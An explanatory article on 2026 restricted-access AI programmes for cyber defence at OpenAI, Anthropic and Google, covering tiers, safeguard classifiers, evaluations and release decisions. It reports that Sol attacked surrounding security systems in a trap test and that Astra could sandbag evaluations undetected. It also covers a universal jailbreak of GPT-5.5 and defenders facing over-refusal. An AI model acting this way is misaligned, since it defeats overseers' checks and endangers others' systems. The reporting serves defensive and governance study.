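# Restricted access to advanced AI for cyber defence

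## What restricted AI cyber-defence programmes are

In a restricted-access programme, an AI company gives a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to users it has approved. Three American companies set up such programmes for cybersecurity in 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started Trusted Access for Cyber in February and now runs it under the name Daybreak. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, started Project Glasswing in April and merged it into its Cyber Verification Program in October. Google started the Fairwind Program in September. The users include banks, software makers, security firms, operators of power and water systems and, at the lower levels of access, individual researchers.

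A language model that can understand and modify complex software can also find the flaws in it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, so models get better at hacking as they get better at coding. The companies expect attackers to get models this capable before long, so they want vetted defenders to have a period in which they can use such models to repair software while most attackers still lack them.

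### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only machines whose owners have installed it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers do not yet know about, so they have had no days to prepare a patch.

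OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a case from the Chrome browser that includes all of these. Chrome runs the JavaScript code on web pages through a component named V8, which compiles the code to make it faster and leaves out safety checks that seem unnecessary. In one place it left out a necessary check, so an undefined value could turn into a very large number. If a web page then used that number as a position in a list, V8 could wrongly treat the position as inside the list, and the page could read or overwrite memory that belonged to something else. The missing check is the vulnerability, and a web page written to trigger it would be the exploit. V8 also confines its memory to a walled-off area, a sandbox, so an attacker would generally need a second flaw to get out. OpenAI's researchers found one of those too, using a restricted model named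 GPT-5.6-Cyber. They reported their findings privately to Google, a practice known as coordinated disclosure, and Google issued a fix.

A criminal would have had to do all the same work up to the report to Google, including reading the code, spotting the missing check and looking for a way out of the sandbox. Defenders also need to write the exploit, because a working one proves that a suspected flaw is real, shows how much damage it could do, and later helps test whether the patch holds. The patch can help attackers too, since they can compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw and then target machines that have not been updated.

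Specialists call a request dual use if its answer would help both a defender and an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". The only evidence that the user owns the code is the word "my", which anyone can type. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, gives the case of researchers who test a server's defences by trying to break into it. Companies hire people to do this, under the names penetration testing and red teaming, and the owner's permission distinguishes their work from a real attack. A model that sees only the text of a request cannot reliably check for that permission, which is the main argument for looking at the person as well as the prompt.

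### What a company can restrict

A company can restrict access to a model, the requests it will answer, or access to a product built on it. The programmes combine these restrictions, but it helps to distinguish them because lifting one does not lift the others.

Anthropic restricted a whole model in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, so people outside the programme also went without its abilities beyond hacking. Approved users did not get a copy of the model, but sent text to servers that Anthropic or a cloud company ran and got text back.

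Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, named this way of releasing AI and made the case for it in *Structured access* (2022). Shevlane proposed that developers let people use a powerful system remotely, under rules the developer enforces, instead of publishing it for anyone to download or withholding it entirely. The developer can then change the rules or withdraw access, and users cannot copy the system or remove its protections. Developers lose this control with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it themselves. Ordinary paid access to a chatbot already fits Shevlane's description, but the cyber programmes also check who the user is and what the work is for.

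A more selective approach is to let everyone use the model but limit which requests it fulfils for each user. The model can be trained to refuse some requests itself. A safeguard classifier, which is a separate automated filter, can also screen requests or answers and block them before the user sees a result. A policy-compliant model is a language model whose developer uses training, outside filters or both to make it follow a written usage policy. Compliance is the aim, but these methods sometimes block permitted requests and allow prohibited ones. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

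OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how the models respond to users with different levels of access. The first request was for a working exploit of a publicly known flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When an ordinary user asked GPT-5.5, either the filter flagged the chat or the model declined and offered a harmless alternative, such as a scanner for affected versions. When a vetted user asked, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. The next request was to run the exploit against a live internet address. GPT-5.5 declined this even for the vetted user. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group, built the tool for attacking a live target and tried it on a local test service.

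It matters a good deal whether a company relaxes the filters outside the model or the model's own trained refusals. In August OpenAI ran an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol, then its general model, completed 1.5% of them with the usual safeguards and 2.0% under the access level that removes the outside filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests because the general model had been trained to refuse them. OpenAI drew the test from the aggressive end of security work, so the results can't be assumed to hold for routine tasks like reviewing code, where filters may well be the main obstacle.

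A restricted model is not necessarily more capable than a general one. Approved users of OpenAI's cyber models at first gained mainly permission to do more, and now gain some extra ability as well. OpenAI said it had trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber evaluation. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits, but worse on an exercise in finding flaws and writing them up, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. Shao reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, outperforms the company's general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks.

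Finally, a company can restrict products built on its model. An approved security firm can build the model into a service and sell that service to customers who are not approved themselves. Under OpenAI's partner scheme, the firm has access to the underlying model but its customers do not, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists examples of how security companies use the models. Check Point uses them to work out which flaws in a customer's systems pose a real risk, and Abnormal uses them to investigate odd behaviour by accounts and AI agents. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* depend on how directly customers can use the model. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff use Claude and hand over finished, reviewed work. It also accepts defensive products whose users cannot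 direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products in which customers can prompt the model themselves.

This third route probably reaches more organisations than the others, since most organisations buy their security from someone else. It also shifts part of the decision about whom to trust from the AI company to the security firm.

### Where the model runs

Other controls apply to the computers involved. Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it, and a protected inference environment limits who can reach the running model, what the model can reach, and who can see the data. It can protect the customer's data, the model, or outsiders' systems. Each of these needs separate measures, some of which interfere with each other, though people tend to speak of "a secure environment" as if it covered all three.

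The customer's data needs protection because a company that asks a model to look for flaws must show it source code, and the model's answers amount to a list of ways to break in. One safeguard is zero data retention (ZDR), the provider's promise not to keep prompts and answers after processing them. Another is customer-managed keys, where the customer holds the encryption keys needed to read the stored data. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

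Protecting the model means preventing unapproved people from accessing it. Someone who steals the model's parameters, or just an approved tester's login, can use the model without being vetted. Encrypting customers' prompts does not prevent this. The relevant measures are strong logins, short-lived credentials and limits on which devices can connect. For example, OpenAI began requiring hardware security keys for all individual Daybreak accounts on 1 September.

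Outsiders' systems can be affected because these models now work as agents, running commands and using tools over many steps without a person approving each one. An agent told to attack a test server may reach a real one because of a set-up mistake or because of how it pursues the task. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in controlled environments, away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to test the boundaries regularly. In the same announcement, OpenAI refers to an incident in which Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was the victim, and states that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

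If a bank runs a cyber model in its own cloud environment, holds the encryption keys and has a promise of zero data retention, its source code is fairly safe from prying. But if that environment has an open internet connection, the model can still reach other people's machines, and the AI company will find this harder to notice because it cannot see the activity. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI gave this lack of visibility as its reason for limiting zero data retention on its permissive models. Anthropic also makes data retention a condition of its programme, except for organisations that already hold an exemption.

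### Anthropic: from Glasswing to the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic. The others are the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; Apple; the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced.

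At this stage Anthropic had published no criteria for applicants. It chose organisations by how much harm an attack on them would cause. On 2 June it added about 150, bringing the total to roughly 200. The new partners had headquarters or offices in more than 15 countries and included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had covered thinly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In the same announcement Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so by that estimate Glasswing had reached well under one per cent of them.

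The Cyber Verification Program began as a more modest programme, separate from Glasswing. Anthropic planned to test new cyber filters on its less powerful Opus models and expected the filters to block some legitimate work, so it promised security professionals a way to apply to have them relaxed. The original programme offered a single level of access and relaxed the safeguards on models that anyone could already buy, while Glasswing provided a model that nobody else could get. In August Anthropic also made the cyber abilities of a newer model, Mythos 5, available through security partners' products and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

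On 6 October Anthropic merged the two programmes under the name of the smaller one, the Cyber Verification Program. The merged programme has three access tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. The tier a user is approved for determines which models they get and which requests the company allows. The old Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, which has the fewest restrictions. Anthropic vets members of this tier together with the US government, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report published in Claims Journal.

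The bigger change is that individuals may apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, which includes the Mythos models, as every tier does. In April, a person had to work for one of about fifty organisations to use a Mythos model for security work. Six months later, an independent bug hunter with a passport and a paid Claude account could apply, with a decision targeted within two days. The version offered at this tier still blocks most offensive work.

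### OpenAI: from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI had started two months before Anthropic, with a model that, unlike Anthropic's, was open to ordinary customers. On 5 February it launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to face fewer blocks on security work, and a small set of invited organisations could request more permissive models. OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits.

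The first purpose-made model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, came on 14 April, a week after Glasswing. It was a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests and could reverse-engineer compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI said it was scaling the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, though only the highest tiers would get the new model. In what reads like a reply to Anthropic's hand-picked list, it also said that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its first named participants were nonetheless similar to Anthropic's. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*, lists Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA and JPMorgan Chase among them, and the last four were also launch partners in Glasswing.

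GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI released the full version on 22 June, and by then it was using the name Daybreak for a wider package of models, tools and partnerships (OpenAI, *Daybreak*, 2026). On 10 August it divided access in two. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the outside cyber filters, and Daybreak Red adds the specially trained cyber models for work such as red teaming and exploit development. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6-Cyber that day and expanded its partner scheme, whose members include Accenture, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare.

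The latest model, GPT-6 Cyber, dates from 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set, which suggests that the company now worries about the agent's conduct as well as the customer's. OpenAI gave it first to a select group of Daybreak Red customers and said that all Red customers would get it over the following weeks. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, a hundred times the sum in February.

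OpenAI and Anthropic both now sort users into tiers and reach further customers through security firms. OpenAI began by loosening the rules on a public model and later added models only for approved users. Anthropic's first model was limited to partners it had chosen, but it later let individuals apply.

### Google's Fairwind Program

Google announced Fairwind on 2 September. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, describes it as a limited access programme that lets governments and trusted partners use Google's cyber-defence tools. The first tools were Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model, and CodeMender, which finds and repairs flaws, according to GadgetBond's *What is Google’s Fairwind Program?* (2026). At that point, the emphasis was on a light, cheap model that could scan large bodies of code repeatedly.

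Within a month, Google had moved closer to its rivals' approach. On 1 October, Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that Google was giving its new leading model to a select group of defenders first, without the cyber guardrails. Four weeks later, Google did the same with its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kovacs (2026), in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, described as limited to vetted defenders for the time being. Google's position is unusual because it runs its own programme, was a launch partner in Anthropic's, and has a cloud business through which some approved customers use Claude.

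## Deciding which models to restrict and when to open them

After training a strong model, a company has to assess how much damage the model could do, choose how to release it, and later decide when to give more people access. Companies publish a good deal about how they evaluate their models but much less about what would persuade them to widen access.

### Measuring what a model can do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model has High cyber capability if it removes an existing limit on how many attacks people can mount, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity and write working exploits for them in many important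 systems that are hardened (given extra defences by their makers). It is also Critical if it can invent a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out, given only a goal. When OpenAI simplified the levels, it explained that a High model could increase the harm hackers already do, while a Critical one could create unprecedented routes to harm.

OpenAI must protect a model rated High against misuse before giving it to outsiders. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security would be adequate. The definitions of High and Critical do not specify who should get access. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

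The two GPT-5.6 models illustrate this. In August, OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber as High and below Critical. It had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber directly on some specialised tasks, and the model improved on them, but not enough to reach Critical. ExploitBench requires an agent to develop a V8 flaw into a full exploit while defences such as the V8 sandbox stay on. Sol did better on it within the standard limit of 300 turns, though GPT-5.6-Cyber narrowed the gap when both had 600. Yet OpenAI offered Sol as its general model and kept GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted users. The capability rating could not have distinguished the two models, but GPT-5.6-Cyber was willing to carry out requests that Sol almost always refused.

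A company that rates its own models has reasons both to understate and to exaggerate how dangerous they are. Outside tests help with both problems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos Preview a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could solve the expert puzzles before April 2025. Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

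Puzzles test one skill at a time, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average across all attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on the technology that runs industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure provides little evidence about its skill with industrial machinery.

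These results could understate or overstate what the model would do in a real attack. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who could use more tokens might get further. But the simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

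The scores were also soon out of date. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had meanwhile become the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks, and AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not confined to one model family.

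AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

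OpenAI's first Critical model was Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the benchmark's vulnerabilities might have been in the model's training data, so it tested Astra on 20 severe V8 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on these than Sol, and it also found and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Experts then directed it at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It produced a web page that, once opened, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the machine.

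The security lab Irregular tested the model with OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 FrontierCyber challenges, against 34 for Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. But it made no successful attack on a fully hardened target in those tests and solved none of the seven hardest challenges, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, while the expert work OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system. The rating therefore took some judgement, and OpenAI seems to have leaned towards caution.

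All these tests assume that the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when pushed to evade the monitors, could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being caught. OpenAI had mostly instructed the model to behave this way and did not report that it did so unprompted. Still, a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. The two responses in the *Preparedness Framework* are to find test methods that overcome the underperformance or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's real ability.

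### Choosing the form of release

In April, Anthropic at first withheld the whole Mythos Preview model. Its own tests had shown a sudden jump in the ability to write exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws it found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway on 29 more. The programmer Simon Willison quotes these figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

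The main advantage of withholding a model is that it does not rely on filters to stop the general public from misusing the model. In spring 2026, AISI researchers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. A universal jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards in general. The Decoder reported that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. The drawback of withholding is that people with no interest in hacking also lose access to the model.

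Anthropic then released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked or limited its work in risky areas, and Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as the same underlying model. Ordinary users therefore get nearly all of the model's capability. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where safeguards blocked or limited Fable's work. Anthropic also has only one model to train, and can serve a newly approved customer without building anything.

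With this arrangement, though, only the safeguards keep the public from using the restricted abilities. A successful jailbreak of Fable could give an attacker much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted users. The same is increasingly true of Anthropic's other models. After a few months of progress, the Opus line has passed a restricted model on CyScenarioBench, a cyber benchmark. Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, which is available only to vetted users, scored 61.7%.

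OpenAI instead built a separate, more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. The public model keeps its own refusals, so it still declines most advanced attack requests from someone who gets past the outside filters. The AISI jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which also had trained refusals, is a reason not to rely on these refusals too heavily.

A separate model also takes more effort, and the developer can misjudge how permissive to make it. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's August test, and approved researchers complained of persistent refusals. OpenAI had made the model for users cleared for advanced work, but it refused a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with the same request. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work in under a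 day that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of on-and-off effort. OpenAI chose that testimonial for its own announcement, but it suggests why professionals wanted more than relaxed filters.

OpenAI released Astra, its most dangerous model to date, to the public on 3 September, two days after announcing its Critical rating. It held back only the advanced cyber uses, which went to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue customers to follow. A Critical model was open to everyone while GPT-5.6-Cyber, rated only High, remained limited to vetted users. These decisions are consistent if good safeguards can make up for greater capability, which is also the assumption behind Fable.

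### Deciding when to open access

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, it said it would need very robust safeguards against cyber misuse before making Mythos-level models generally available. The safeguards had to be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to avoid interfering with legitimate security work. Anthropic had not yet built them and, as far as it knew, neither had any other developer. It said it had to move quickly because it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and those companies might release them without such safeguards.

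The earliest date in that forecast was 2 December 2026, but Anthropic's closest rival caught up sooner. GPT-5.5 was already on sale when Anthropic made the forecast, and it had completed one of the same simulated attacks as Mythos Preview, though Epoch AI's index puts it somewhat behind. Any doubt ended three months later, when Astra escaped from a hardened browser, the kind of feat Anthropic had cited in April to explain why it was withholding Mythos Preview. By October, Google also had a model that it would provide without guardrails only to vetted defenders.

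It is less clear whether "many" companies have caught up, or whether any will release such a model without safeguards. OpenAI and Google both put safeguards on theirs, but users can remove any safeguards from open-weight models. AISI found that one open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, was comparable in cyber tests to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. AISI warned that this did not predict whether open models would make the same jump as Mythos Preview. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since written that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Counting from April 2026, that would put a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027, close to Anthropic's original range.

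Anthropic released Mythos-level ability to the public as Fable, but this did not permanently solve the problem of safeguards. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic delayed some launches as a result.

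Johnson's report conflates the pause on general release with another delay Amodei announced the same day. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. That delay was mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it follows human intentions and values. The pause on general release concerns models that Anthropic has already trained, and it depends on the filters. The passage Johnson quotes gives no date or test score that would end the pause. Because Amodei wrote of "general" release, Anthropic can presumably still give new models to vetted users in the meantime.

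Filters must meet a higher standard as models become more capable, so filters that were good enough for one generation may not be for the next. If models keep improving faster than filters, each new model will first go through a period of restricted access, possibly a long one.

OpenAI moved faster with Astra, releasing it to the public 27 days after saying that it could not rule out Critical capability. In the weeks before release, it paused some training and internal work on Astra and strengthened its protections against both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. In tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI also set a trap based on the hardest tasks in an exploit-writing benchmark, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to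 do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI concluded that these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's standard for release. Astra did not refuse 8.5% of jailbreak requests. That would be alarming if refusals were the only defence, since an attacker can keep trying, but OpenAI also runs outside filters and investigates suspicious accounts. It accepted more false alarms in exchange for this protection and warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, even work with no obvious link to security. The standard leaves a lot to the company's judgement. Outsiders can see that Astra improved on Sol, but they can't tell how much improvement would have been enough.

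### Whether restriction is marketing

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and will sell them a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He suggested that some people in the industry use safety as a reason to keep AI in few hands, and said OpenAI would err on the side of broader release.

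OpenAI was also restricting models. It reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for its highest tiers about a week before these remarks became news, and limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders about two weeks after them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* reports Altman's justification that OpenAI wanted to help companies secure themselves and needed to start quickly. Anthropic could have said the same about Glasswing. OpenAI's position is partly defensible because the general models beneath its cyber versions stayed on public sale, whereas Anthropic withheld a general-purpose model from everyone outside its programme.

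The evidence suggests that Anthropic did not make up the danger. AISI and Epoch AI both found a real jump in capability. Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he thought the caution was justified in this case. He also checked an Anthropic researcher's description of a 27-year-old bug that let anyone crash a server running the OpenBSD operating system. He found a matching fix from March 2026 in OpenBSD's public records, and the surrounding code was about 27 years old.

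A better criticism is that the danger was real but withholding the model achieved little, since the public could soon use GPT-5.5. The Decoder raised this doubt when AISI's results came out. But Anthropic could not have counted on a rival catching up within weeks, and by Epoch AI's figures GPT-5.5 had not quite caught up.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic profits from its restraint. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcements of 30 November. Investors may have liked the caution, or the attention, or something unrelated, and the rise does not show why Anthropic acted. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has kept informing the public about AI's risks even when this led people to accuse it of hype or of seeking regulation that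 would favour it. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), adds that the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Delaying a finished product normally costs money, but Amodei also argues there that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, so by his own account restraint can be both sincere and good for business.

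## Setting what the model may do at each access level

Once a company decides how to release a model, it has to write down which requests the model should carry out for which users, and then get the model to follow those rules. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to refuse some requests, add filters that block others, and let weaker models handle some of the blocked requests. An access tier relaxes only some of these restrictions, so even approved users run into refusals.

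### The written rules

In July, after US export controls had kept Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks, Anthropic published the rules behind the model's cyber classifiers. The rules sort requests into four groups, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless.

The prohibited group covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software and moving stolen data out of a network. High-risk dual-use work includes penetration testing, writing exploits and gaining extra privileges on a machine. Low-risk dual-use work includes scanning publicly reachable systems and looking for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. The benign group includes fixing known flaws, reading logs, responding to intrusions and taking malware apart to see how it works.

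Anthropic admits that defenders regularly do some of the things it prohibits, including hiding from security software. It prohibits these activities anyway because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. Because high-risk dual-use work is acceptable only with authorisation, Anthropic planned to block it on Fable 5 until it had better ways to give access only to people it knew to be legitimate. The tiers it introduced in October look like its attempt to provide such access.

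The rule on finding vulnerabilities depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants Fable to find a flaw if many widely available models could find it too, since attackers then gain little and the owner can fix it. Anthropic tries to block searches for very complex flaws that usually only top experts can find. This threshold will change as rival models improve. It is also hard to apply, because nobody knows at the time of the request how difficult a flaw will be to find. A filter has to act on the prompt or wait until the model has started to answer.

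OpenAI pays more attention to scale and to how much the model does by itself. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the general rules allow people to use the model for debugging, finding vulnerabilities in code and automating a company's security operations. They prohibit malicious uses and some high-risk research, such as long-running vulnerability research by agents and chaining exploits against other people's live systems. OpenAI expects a serious attack to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so it makes sense to restrict long autonomous runs more tightly than single questions.

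### How the rules become behaviour

A developer trains a model to refuse by using examples of requests to decline and requests to answer, until the model usually responds correctly to new ones. Because the trained refusal is part of the model, the developer can't simply switch it off for one customer. The more reliable way to relax it is to train another version, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

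Safeguard classifiers are easier to adjust, because they run separately from the model and the company can use different settings for different accounts. OpenAI screens GPT-5.6 conversations in two stages. A fast classifier first picks out conversations about sensitive subjects, including cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then identifies which category of the rules the answer falls under, and blocks it if the risk is high. On GPT-5.6 Sol and a cheaper model, Terra, other classifiers also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. If they detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the answer until another check decides whether to block it.

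OpenAI tested the whole system on a deliberately difficult set of cases, many of them borderline, and it caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber activity, compared with 94.8% for biology. OpenAI doesn't report a false-alarm rate with these figures, so it is unclear how much legitimate work the filters block. An attacker who needs hundreds of exchanges has to get past the filters repeatedly, but a defender's agent working through a large program could also set off a false alarm in any of hundreds of exchanges.

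Some false alarms are intentional. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A wider margin blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much wider than that of any earlier release, and expected to allow many low-risk dual-use requests but still block a large fraction of them.

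A request blocked on one model may still run on another. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, when the classifiers on Opus 5 or 5.5 flag exploit writing, penetration testing or a search for flaws in compiled programs, Claude may rerun the request on the older Opus 4.8 and notify the user of the switch. Users can still scan source code for vulnerabilities on the newer models. Fable 5 and 5.1 also hand offensive security requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns users to expect this often. OpenAI similarly lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

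This is a sensible compromise where the older model can do the job. An attacker gets no more help than was already on sale, and a defender may still get a useful answer. But the defender loses the stronger model on the tasks where its extra skill might matter most. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a switch to an older model. Asking for a summary of an incident report that quotes the attacker's commands could presumably trigger one. The conversation then stays on the older model until the user switches back, and the same text may cause another switch if it is still in the conversation.

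It matters to developers whether a classifier or the model itself refused a request. Approval for a higher tier may well solve the problem if a classifier blocked the work, but it may not help if the model declined because of its training. Anthropic labels both as refusals in its API and adds a field that identifies the classifier responsible.

### What each tier permits

The table shows the work each company intends to allow at each level. Detection engineering means writing rules that recognise signs of an attack, and adversary emulation means imitating real attackers' methods. Triage means sorting reported flaws by urgency.

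| Access level | Permitted work | What changes |
|---|---|---|
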